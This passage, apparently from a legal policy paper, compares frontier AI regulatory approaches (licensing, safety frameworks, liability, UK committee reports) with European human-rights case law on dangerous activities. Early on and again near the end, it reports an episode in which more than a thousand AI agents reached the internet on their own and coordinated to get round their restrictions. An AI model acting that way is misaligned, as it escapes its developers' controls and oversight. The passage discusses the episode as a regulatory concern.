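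The sponsors argue mainly from what the companies have admitted. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build something more advanced. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each committed to stop or delay development if a model outgrew their safeguards, and alleges that none has taken meaningful steps to honour this. It also cites an episode, disclosed in July, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents reached the internet on their own and worked together to get round their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. These are good reasons to doubt that developers can police themselves, but they are weaker evidence for requiring a licence, since an official who reviewed the plan before training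 might not have foreseen the episode either.

Casar objects to relying on published frameworks because each company ends up working to its own tolerance for risk, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry." Some people inside the companies agree that the law should stop certain work altogether. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who support the bill.

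*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how governments could introduce prior authorisation gradually, without starting with a pause. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs. As models became more capable, regulators would require a risk assessment before each run, similar to the "safety case" in which a nuclear operator presents evidence that its plant is safe enough to build and run. Outside assessors could comment on the assessment. Eventually regulators might have to approve particular runs in advance, as they already do for some high-risk biological experiments and for rocket launches. They would block a run unless they were satisfied that the risk was low enough, so the developer would bear the burden of proof. That is the main attraction of licensing for people who think nobody yet understands these systems.

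Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Some in the industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, and President Trump describes AI as a race that the United States must win. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds usable templates in aircraft certification, the staged approval of medicines and nuclear accident prevention, but warns that an American licensing law could be challenged under the First and Fourteenth Amendments and administrative law. A European parliament would face different constitutional limits.

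Governments may block models even without a licensing law. In June 2026 President Trump's officials in effect limited where Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models, and they persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Supporters of a licensing statute can reply to critics that, with a written procedure, a developer would at least know what it has to prove and how to appeal.

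### Published safety frameworks and incident reports

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. On this view, a licensing authority would have to decide today which tests a model must pass, and would still be applying them after they had stopped measuring anything important. A developer can revise its own framework much sooner than an authority can revise its tests. If the law requires the developer to publish its framework and follow it, outsiders can compare what it promised with what it did.

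Developers had such documents before any law required them. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains, each specifies capability levels that trigger stronger security and stricter controls on release. Legislators could therefore build on existing practice, which probably explains much of the approach's political success. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, sees signs of a consensus around published frameworks even though the federal government has opposed state regulation. Its examples include laws in California, New York and Illinois and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

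California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenues above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework. All covered developers must issue a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law is milder than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the earlier bill would have required annual independent audits and much quicker incident reports, and that SB 53 focuses on deployment. SB 53's effect depends a good deal on the officials who carry it out. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of the law's first year, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

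New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes both laws as sharing a core of published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting. New York's act also sets up an oversight office and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

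Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It requires an independent third party to audit a developer's safety practices. No other American jurisdiction required this at the time. Dunne (2026) thinks the three states designed their laws to fit together, with shared definitions and coverage. In Dunne's view, California supplies the transparency rules, New York the oversight office and Illinois the audits. If so, Illinois has restored the audit requirement that California gave up. A company that sells the same model in all three states may in practice face something close to a national system.

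Critics say that publication requirements let companies decide whether their own safety practices are adequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. That seems true of the state laws, under which a developer can comply by following a weak framework. It is less true of European law, which requires developers of the most capable models to mitigate the risks as well as describe them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* raises a different problem, which is that capability thresholds determine what the developer must do but largely do not specify which customers may obtain a dangerous capability.

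### Federal proposals with outside checks

Two American proposals keep the published framework but have outsiders judge it. The more detailed one is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Its sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They had released another draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026, the same week OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law (Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

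The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which carries the duties of the tiers below it.

- *Frontier developers* have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
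- *Large frontier developers* also have gross revenues above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. They must publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, follow it, and undergo a yearly independent audit.
- *Very large frontier developers* have revenues above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion. They must retain an independent verification organisation with continuing access to their unredacted records.

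Under the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, an auditor checks whether a company complies, while a verifier has the harder job of deciding whether its framework and precautions are good enough. This division is necessary because the bill defines a framework simply as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so even inadequate protocols would meet the definition. The government would license verifiers rather than models, but could restrict a model in an emergency. This puts the bill somewhere between a transparency law and a system of statutory duties.

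Under the American test, a verifier must ask whether the precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas the Strasbourg standard under Article 2 requires reducing that risk to the reasonable minimum. A very useful model might therefore pass the American test even though its developer had neglected a cheap precaution, the kind of omission that counted against Turkey in *Öneryıldız*.

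The bill is also aimed at large disasters. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least fifty deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in one of a few ways, such as through help with a biological or cyber weapon or a model's escape from human control. An AI accident that killed as many people as the explosion at Ümraniye would fall below the threshold unless enough survivors were seriously injured. Article 2 has no minimum number of deaths, so a Convention state that copied the threshold would need other rules for smaller accidents.

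The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, so it would displace much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. It would leave generally applicable state laws alone. The sponsors of the Act and of the Sanders and Casar bill will have to start again if Congress does not pass their bills before the current term ends in early January 2027. The Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democratic victory in the November elections has improved the prospects for AI legislation generally, but Wilkins doubts whether more moderate Democrats will support a permit system.

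Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a weaker draft bill among lawmakers. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) summarises its main provisions. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their advanced models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. If evaluators found an imminent risk of one of three kinds of catastrophe, they would report it to the department, which could ask a federal judge to suspend the model. A catastrophe would have to kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, which are about the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act.

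The draft drew angry criticism from AI safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it arguably makes a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. The draft would reportedly bar other federal departments from suspending a model under the framework, which gives this criticism some support. But the FRONTIER Act also provides only one route for acting on imminent catastrophic risk. The sharper difference is that its Secretary of Commerce could issue an order without first going to a judge. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). The company then said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked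 AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The draft remains a company's proposal with no legal force.

### Safety duties under a regulator

Supporters of statutory duties want the law to require a result, or at least a serious effort to achieve it, and to let developers choose the method. They share the transparency camp's worry that detailed rules go out of date, but they think a company should be accountable for the quality of its precautions as well as its honesty about them. Unlike licensing, this approach does not require officials to approve every model, so they can concentrate on the ones that cause concern.

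*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a familiar legal requirement to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Its weakness for a new technology is that regulators and courts must decide what is reasonable, perhaps before the industry has settled on good practice.

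The European Union's AI Act already binds Convention states. Its rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. They cover any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. All providers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations presents a systemic risk, and its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Sanders and Casar bill uses the same threshold, while California's law and the FRONTIER Act use one ten times as high.

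In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out how developers can meet these duties. Its chapter on safety and security calls for a safety framework much like the one used in California, but in Europe the framework is attached to a legal duty to reduce risk. Companies that sign the voluntary code can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse have to show this in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta declined.

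The EU is not a party to the Convention, so someone who thought the AI Act too weak would have to sue a member state. Member states remain responsible under the Convention after they transfer powers to the EU, although they may have little room to change a regulation they all apply. Convention states outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Turkey, have to make their own rules.

In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill includes a clause on AI companies, though the bill's main purpose is to protect the networks and information systems behind essential services. If enacted, it would be law in a Convention state, but a cyber security law is a narrow way to address a danger such as biological weapons. An Australian proposal sets out six duties for AI developers. It is not law, and because Australia is outside the Convention, the proposal serves only as a model.

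Those who prefer a licence can reply that a regulator that can step in only after release may be too late, particularly with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run and which its developer cannot recall. CSIS reports that the US federal government worries that overregulation will discourage AI development. A duty of care could also discourage development if companies could not tell in advance what would satisfy it.

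### Liability after harm

Supporters of liability want the people who profit from a dangerous technology to pay for its accidents. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which had earlier supported licensing, argues for this in a summary of its model strict liability bill. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts have long applied this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, and the institute compares frontier AI to blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals, which remain highly risky even with safeguards.

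The institute's second argument is that victims could not get the evidence they need under negligence, the usual alternative to strict liability. They would have to prove that the developer was careless, which the institute calls an impossible burden because a few companies make the decisions about design, training and safety out of public view. It also objects that frontier developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or repair the underlying model. Published frameworks reduce the problem of evidence to some extent, but they describe what a company intended to do, and a victim needs to know what happened with a particular model on a particular occasion.

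The July 2026 text of the Future of Life Institute (2026) bill defines a "chain of development", which is meant to stop developers from passing on the blame. The chain includes each frontier developer whose acts or omissions in designing, training, modifying or releasing a model or its predecessors contributed to the capabilities or configuration that resulted in the harm. The maker of a base model therefore stays in the chain when another company fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a particular use). The harms covered include more than $1 billion of property damage over any twelve months. The FRONTIER Act counts damage from a single incident, so many smaller losses over a year could add up to a covered harm under the institute's bill but not under the FRONTIER Act.

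The bill is a template for American state legislatures. It has no force until one of them enacts it, and even then it would not bind a Convention state.

Liability has an advantage over the other approaches because it doesn't require officials to know in advance which precautions work. The developer usually knows most about its own model, and the prospect of paying for every death gives it a reason to use that knowledge. But the incentive is limited by what the developer could pay. A company has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse. The comparison with explosives also supports requiring permits, because governments require them for storing explosives in addition to imposing liability for damage.

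### What the two UK parliamentary committees recommended

In Britain, two parliamentary select committees have recently recommended combining several of these approaches. Their reports directly concern a Convention state, but they are advisory and do not change the law.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found many laws that might apply to AI but no single body to coordinate them. The committee's announcement of the report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), explains that these laws apply mainly when someone uses a system, so responsibility falls on users more than designers. Regulators cannot test systems before release or stop a release that they consider too risky. Regulators had told the committee much the same, and Computer Weekly reports that bodies including Ofcom, the communications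 regulator, and the Information Commissioner's Office have no power to approve or refuse new AI products in advance.

The committee asked the government for a dedicated AI Bill that would:

- ban uses that are incompatible with human rights, after public consultation on the details, with subliminal techniques and misuse of biometric data as possible candidates;
- require prior approval for other systems that pose a high risk to human rights;
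- oblige everyone in the supply chain to exercise due diligence, according to their role and the gravity of the risk;
- require transparency throughout a system's life;
- create a single, independent regulator with power to set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing.

Low-risk systems would face fewer requirements. During the inquiry, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member, compared AI with the pharmaceutical industry. She said both can do enormous good and a lot of damage, and that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. The committee also thought developers were far too free to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which is similar to the Future of Life Institute's complaint about contracts.

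The committee recommended prior approval mainly to protect people from discrimination and to protect their privacy and their right to an effective remedy, not because a model might help someone to kill. Its examples included the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places, and a company could train a very capable model without building any of the systems the committee had in mind. The report is evidence that British parliamentarians regard prior approval as a workable way to protect rights, but not that they think the right to life under Article 2 requires it.

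*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the United Kingdom has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier models. The committee praised the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests these models, but pointed out that it is not a regulator and relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. That cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents, and it provides no way to resolve a disagreement between the institute and a company about whether a model is safe. In the committee's view, a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risks are acceptable.

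The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements and made recommendations on each. Several of the gaps correspond closely to the Öneryıldız list. The lack of safety evidence before release relates to licensing. Weak controls on training, containment and a company's internal use of its models relate to operation and security. The gaps in access to models, independent verification and incident reporting relate to supervision. The committee also wanted definitions of acceptable risk, a power to restrict or halt deployment, stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, better liability and redress, and protection for whistleblowers.

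The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought that no single approach would be enough and suggested that the government might need five together: targeted legislation on known risks, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It recognised that companies based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models, a difficulty that no domestic statute can remove. Britain can still set conditions for selling or using those models in its market, but it has much less control over how a foreign company trains them or over an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

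## Whether permission is needed before the activity starts

Licensing and setting up are the first two stages on the Öneryıldız list. They belong together because the terms on which a state permits a dangerous activity largely determine how dangerous it will be. Istanbul City Council opened a tip without gas drains on a slope, and every later precaution had to make up for that choice. It is uncertain whether Article 2 requires a licence, because no known judgment concerns a state that required none but regulated every other stage well. The decided cases do show what the Court expects before an activity starts, although most of the detail comes from Article 8 cases.

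### Permissions that failed to protect anyone

In the two most relevant Article 2 cases, the authorities had approved the activity. Turkey had a permit system, but the tip at Ümraniye opened without meeting the technical standards. The European Court of Human Rights thought the duty to protect the neighbours was especially strong because the authorities "themselves had set up the site and authorised its operation". A state that approves an activity therefore takes on more responsibility for it, which might lead a cautious government to avoid giving approvals and let companies operate without them.

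*Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), the school shooting case, concerned the state's duty after it has issued a licence. The Court treated the use of firearms as a dangerous activity and applied the Öneryıldız formula. The licence was properly issued, since the student had met the statutory conditions and attended a personal interview. He later posted material online that cast doubt on whether he should have a gun. A police officer interviewed him and let him keep it, and he attacked the school the next morning.

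The Court held that the authorities must intervene once they learn of facts that raise concrete suspicions about whether a gun owner still meets the requirements. Finnish law allowed the police to seize the gun as a precaution on fairly slight grounds, and doing so would hardly have interfered with anyone's other rights. The Court found a violation of Article 2 even though Finland's Court of Appeal had declined to treat the officer's decision not to seize the gun as a cause of the killings. Judge Eicke, dissenting in part, thought the majority had used hindsight to create new requirements, which the police would find difficult to apply.

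The Court relied on the same duty in *Svrtan v. Croatia* (2024), where the authorities had not acted decisively on serious allegations that a man possessed illegal weapons. He had no valid licence for them to review, so the duty seems to follow from the danger of the weapon rather than from the state's earlier permission.

Applied to AI, these cases suggest that approval before training would not be enough. Developers learn much of what a model can do only as they train and test it, so an authority would need the power to change or withdraw its approval if the model turned out to be more dangerous than the developer predicted.

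### Plants with no permit or no proper study

The Court has come closest to condemning a state for not requiring a licence in *Jugheli and Others v. Georgia* (2017), an Article 8 case about a power station. The plant stood in the middle of Tbilisi, about four metres from a block of flats, and had been running since 1939. In 1996 Georgia passed a law requiring such plants to obtain an environmental permit based on an impact study, but it covered only new activities. A later decree gave older plants until 1 January 2009 to submit their studies. The Tbilisi plant had no filters on its chimneys, and experts found that the combined toxicity of its emissions was twice the norm.

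The Georgian government argued that nothing illegal had happened because the permit rule did not yet apply to the plant. The Court saw this gap as the main problem. It held that Georgia had left a dangerous activity in a "legal vacuum", repeated the Öneryıldız formula and found a violation of Article 8. A government therefore cannot avoid responsibility for a dangerous activity just because it never approved it.

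*Jugheli* does not establish that a missing permit alone is enough for a violation, because virtually no environmental rules applied to the plant and the authorities did nothing effective when the plant ignored a request to install filters. The Court also declined to say exactly what Georgia should have done. Georgia has since amended its environmental law, according to the Council of Europe's *Jugheli and others v. Georgia*.

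Romania, by contrast, had given the gold mine in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) an operating licence in 1998. On 30 January 2000 a dam burst at the mine, in Baia Mare, releasing about 100,000 cubic metres of cyanide-contaminated water. The Council of Europe's *Tătar v. Romania* records Hungary's estimate that the spill killed 1,000 tonnes of fish. Vasile Tătar and his son Paul, who lived nearby, complained under Article 2 that the mine endangered their lives.

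The Court chose to decide the case under Article 8, as it had with earlier environmental complaints. ECHR Blog's *Environmental Pollution Judgment* (2009) reports that the Court faulted Romania for not sufficiently evaluating the risks of the extraction method and for keeping the scientific studies from the public. InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, summarises the duty as assessing the risks both when granting the operating permit and after the accident. The licence did not help Romania because the authorities had not adequately assessed the risks before granting it.

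### What has to happen before authorisation

The fullest account of that work is in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in October 2025. Two environmental organisations and six young people relied on Articles 2 and 8 to challenge Norway's 2016 decision to grant ten licences for petroleum exploration in the Barents Sea. The Court examined the complaint only under Article 8. It unanimously found no violation, as Heri and Jamali (2025) explain in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*.

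Norway won, but the judgment requires an adequate, timely and comprehensive assessment before a state authorises a potentially dangerous activity that may expose people to serious effects of climate change. The assessment must be made in good faith and use the best available science. For petroleum production, it must include an estimate of the greenhouse gases the project will cause, including those released when customers abroad burn the fuel. The authorities must also check that the project is compatible with their national and international obligations on climate change, and consult the public while "all options are still open".

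Norway makes decisions about offshore oil in three stages. The government first opens an area of sea after a general assessment. It then licenses companies to explore, which formally requires no assessment. A company that finds oil must submit a plan for development and operation, normally with a separate assessment, and cannot extract anything until the government approves the plan. The Court agreed with the applicants that the assessments behind the 2016 licences were not fully comprehensive. It accepted that a fuller assessment could come later because an exploration licence gives a company no legitimate expectation that the government will approve its plan. Norway's Supreme Court had also held that the authorities must refuse a plan if climate and environmental considerations at the time require it.

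The Norwegian Grandparents' Climate Campaign, which intervened in the case, argued that the final stage is too late to change direction. It added that officials can make a large effect look small by dividing it among several assessments. The Court did not adopt this argument, but it was concerned that the ministry can waive the final assessment and had apparently approved several projects without examining their effect on the climate. It warned that widespread waivers could completely undermine the assessment's purpose, then relied partly on the government's assurance that it would assess climate effects in future.

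In Norway, a public authority had to make a decision, based on a study, before the most harmful part of the activity could begin. No such decision had been made for the Tbilisi plant. The Court would probably look for this kind of decision in any activity with a high risk to life, whether or not the state called it a "licence". On the demanding reading of the list, such a decision would be required, while on the deferential reading a state could still try to show that another arrangement protected people equally well.

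The amount of prior study required seems to vary with the hazard. The European Court of Human Rights guide to environmental case law mentions a Maltese case in which the authorities had allowed firework displays during two weeks of each year without an impact study. The Court drew no conclusion from the omission. In a Romanian case about the smell from a rubbish tip beside a prison, the lack of a prior study counted against the state.

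The Court made all of these rulings on prior study under Article 8, and *Greenpeace Nordic* is also specific to climate change. In that judgment the Court observed that it has "to a great extent" applied the same principles under Articles 2 and 8 in environmental cases. It is therefore reasonable to expect a similar duty where lives are at stake, but the Court has not yet stated one.

### Approval and notice under AI laws

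Neither the EU nor the United Kingdom requires a company to obtain approval before it trains a frontier model, uses it internally or releases it to the public. The EU does require a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or after the company knows that it will. Companies plan their computing long in advance, so the notice will often be due before training starts.

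Notice can work almost like a permit if the law adds a waiting period. Under EU merger rules, companies must notify the Commission of a large merger and wait for its clearance before completing the deal. The AI Act has no such waiting period, so a company that has given notice can continue training its model and release it without waiting for an answer.

American law requires less before training. California does not require notice of a training run. The FRONTIER Act would not ordinarily require an official to approve a model. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. These reports would at least give the government information about models the public has never seen.

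Notice alone is unlikely to satisfy Article 2 if the authority cannot act on it. The councils in Istanbul had known about the methane for almost two years before the explosion, and their knowledge was a large part of the case against Turkey. A government that requires notice of dangerous models but gives itself no power to refuse them could worsen its legal position, because it could no longer claim that it didn't know about the danger.

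### What the thresholds measure

All of these regimes use the amount of computation in training as their first test of whether their rules cover a model. Developers can roughly estimate the number of operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters in use (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data.

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

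Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's threshold of 10²⁶. The main advantage of this measure is that a company knows the figure before training begins, so a law can impose duties before anyone can test the model.

But the figure measures the computation used in training, and developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses about 37 billion parameters at a time, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, yet the model rivalled the leading American ones of the day. A single threshold can also miss specialised models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, set its reporting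 threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models but at 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Its drafters evidently thought that a model trained on biological data could be dangerous with a thousandth of the computation.

Revenue is a worse guide to danger. California's $500 million revenue test and the similar ones in the FRONTIER Act reasonably spare companies that could not afford the paperwork, but they do not distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, since a well-funded start-up could train an enormous model before selling anything. Legislators also change the thresholds for reasons largely unrelated to risk. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an earlier draft of the federal bill would have required every large developer to retain a licensed verifier. The FRONTIER Act would require this only of "very large" developers.

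Under *Öneryıldız*, a state would find it easier to defend a threshold that tracked the risk. The Georgian law in *Jugheli* classified activities by their scope, location and substance, and put power plants in the category that could cause serious and irreversible harm to health. The Court used this classification as evidence that the plant was dangerous. An EU member state might likewise find it hard to argue that models above the AI Act's threshold are ordinary products, because the Act presumes that they pose systemic risk. However, the Act's concept of systemic risk is broader than danger to life.

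Thresholds are less of a problem when officials can make exceptions or change them, but this flexibility helps only if someone monitors the models below the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model as presenting a systemic risk, and a company can argue that a larger one does not. Restrepo notes that the computing threshold in the FRONTIER Act would be adjustable by rule.

Older models raise the issue on which Georgia lost its case. The AI Act gives companies until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. Those two years are much shorter than the twelve Georgia allowed its power plants, and other laws still apply to the models in the meantime. A permanent exemption for existing models would be harder to justify.

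### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion plans to train a model with one trillion parameters, all used for every token, on 20 trillion tokens. Training will take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which passes every threshold mentioned so far. The company wants to offer the model in both Europe and California. For the licensing proposal, assume that the Sanders and Casar bill has become law, that its initial pause has ended and that the model does not count as superintelligence.

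| Moment | EU rules | California law | Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | No approval. The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass 10²⁵ operations. | No approval and no notice of the run. The company's published framework must say how it handles catastrophic risk. | **An authority could say no.** The company needs a charter to build the model and must submit its plans. |
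| During training | No approval. The company must assess and reduce systemic risks. | No approval. The company must follow its framework. | Depends on the terms of the charter. |
| Internal use | No separate approval. | No approval. The company periodically sends the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. | Depends on the terms of the charter. |
| Public release | No approval. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, it normally gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by this point. | No approval. The company publishes a transparency report at or before release. | **An authority could say no.** The company needs final approval. |
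| After release | **An authority could say no.** The Commission can restrict the model or have it withdrawn. | The state can seek penalties for breaches, but the law creates no power to withdraw the model. | Depends on the terms of the charter and approval. |

The run passes 10²⁵ operations when it is about a twelfth complete, but the EU notice is due earlier because the company already knows the run will pass that threshold. California's duties also begin early, since they cover a company that has started training and intends to pass 10²⁶ operations. Neither the EU nor California requires an official to decide anything before the public can use the model.

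A European government defending these rules in Strasbourg could point out that the company has to assess the risks itself and that the Commission can remove the model later. This defence is reasonable for a model that runs only on the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off, but weak for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. Refusing permission for an open-weight model would only work before its release, and the AI Act lets the company decide whether to release it. The Act has no equivalent of Norway's final stage of approval, which persuaded the Court to excuse the gaps in earlier assessments.

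The comparison with Norway also suggests that approval at release may come too late. Exploring for oil causes little of the harm that the applicants feared, since most of it comes from extracting and burning the oil. An AI model can cause harm before its release, as the OpenAI agents that got onto the internet in July showed. If internal use is dangerous, the reasoning in *Greenpeace Nordic* suggests that the decision should come before that use begins. The Sanders and Casar bill could provide for this through its charters, but only if the department wrote suitable conditions into them.

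A more gradual system could add such a decision without requiring a permit for every training run. The company would give notice of the run, submit a risk assessment once early tests showed what the model could do, and wait a fixed period before using the model widely within the company. The authority could object during that period. This would resemble the staged approach in *Domestic frontier AI regulation*.

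### Objections to licensing

The most obvious drawback of requiring permission is delay. A regulator that had to approve every new model would hold up useful ones along with dangerous ones, and companies often release several versions in a year. Legislators could reduce the delay by setting deadlines for decisions and requiring fresh approval only for substantial changes. The European Court of Human Rights guide also explains that, under the Court's case law, authorities may decide without comprehensive and measurable data on every aspect of a matter, provided that they can predict and evaluate the effects in advance.

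A government that rejected licensing because of the delay would need evidence for its choice. In *Jugheli*, Tbilisi's City Hall had advised against moving the power plant because the country was in an acute energy crisis, which is at least as serious a reason as falling behind in AI. The European Court of Human Rights said the state must justify such a burden on a few people with "detailed and rigorous data", and Georgia had produced no relevant studies. The argument about foreign competition is harder to answer, because a licence in one country doesn't slow a rival in another, although a state can still bar any model from its own market, including one built abroad.

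Critics also fear that licensing would protect the companies that already dominate the industry. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recommended a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, some suspected he wanted to keep out competitors. Large companies can spread the cost of an application over far more revenue than small ones can, and regulators may come to depend on them for expertise. Supporters reply that only a handful of companies can afford to train models above the thresholds, and that a licence would add little to the cost of training.

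That reply is fairly convincing today, but it weakens as training becomes cheaper. Exempting small companies would help competition but would leave out some dangerous models. A better rule would apply the same safety test to every model above the threshold and charge smaller applicants less. The law would also have to keep the regulator independent of the companies, a separation that Istanbul's permit system lacked.

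The most serious objection to licensing is that nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to decide who should get a licence. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. An official might approve a harmful model because it passed the wrong tests, or refuse a harmless one out of caution. The Finnish police had a much easier task because they were assessing one applicant and a familiar weapon, yet their interview with him gave no sign of what he would do.

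Supporters of licensing have two good replies. Published frameworks and outside audits depend on the same imperfect tests, so weak measurement counts against them as well. A licensing law can also place the burden of proof on the developer, so that uncertainty leads to more testing or a limited release instead of automatic approval. *Tătar* gives this some support, since Romania could not rely on a licence it had granted without properly evaluating the risks. But the regulator must still decide how much proof is enough, without setting a standard so high that it amounts to a ban or so low that officials endorse whatever the company gives them. A state would do better to start with narrow approvals that are easy to withdraw, and to widen them as the evidence improves.

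## Who writes the rules for operation and security

Paragraph 90 of Öneryıldız requires rules on operation and security, which for frontier AI include who may use a model before release and which tests come first. Most frontier AI laws leave these matters largely to the developer, which writes a safety framework and must then follow it. Paragraph 90 doesn't specify who has to draft the details. A state might write them itself, approve what a company has written, or order the company to write something. The Court has dealt with examples of these arrangements in cases about rubbish, diving and drug trials, but it hasn't chosen between them in any known judgment.

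### Distances, fences and drains

Turkey's 1991 waste regulations are a good example of rules geared to a particular hazard, and they left the operator less freedom on some points than on others. They required new tips to be at least 1,000 metres from the nearest housing and working tips to be fenced, and anyone could check both. They also required drains for methane but let the operator choose what to do with the gas. District councils also had a general duty to take all necessary measures to keep a working tip from harming people.

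The specific rules made the general duty much easier to apply. In May 1991 the experts could list by number the regulations that the Ümraniye tip broke, without arguing over what was "necessary". The rules also made it hard for officials to plead ignorance. The European Court of Human Rights held that the departments in charge of the tip must have known about the methane, particularly because Turkey had specific regulations on it. But the judges faulted Istanbul City Council for failing to take urgent measures both before and after the regulations came out, so a government cannot excuse itself by saying it was slow to write rules for a known hazard.

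The Turkish drafters had an advantage over AI regulators because the chemistry was settled. Methane explodes when it makes up 5% to 15% of the air, and the usual remedy is to pump it out through perforated pipes while the tip stays open. Nobody can give a comparable range for a dangerous AI capability. But some of what can go wrong in running a model depends on yes-or-no facts, such as whether a test machine is connected to the internet or whether a company encrypts the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which a thief could use to run a copy). A legislature can write rules on such points without first settling how dangerous the model is.

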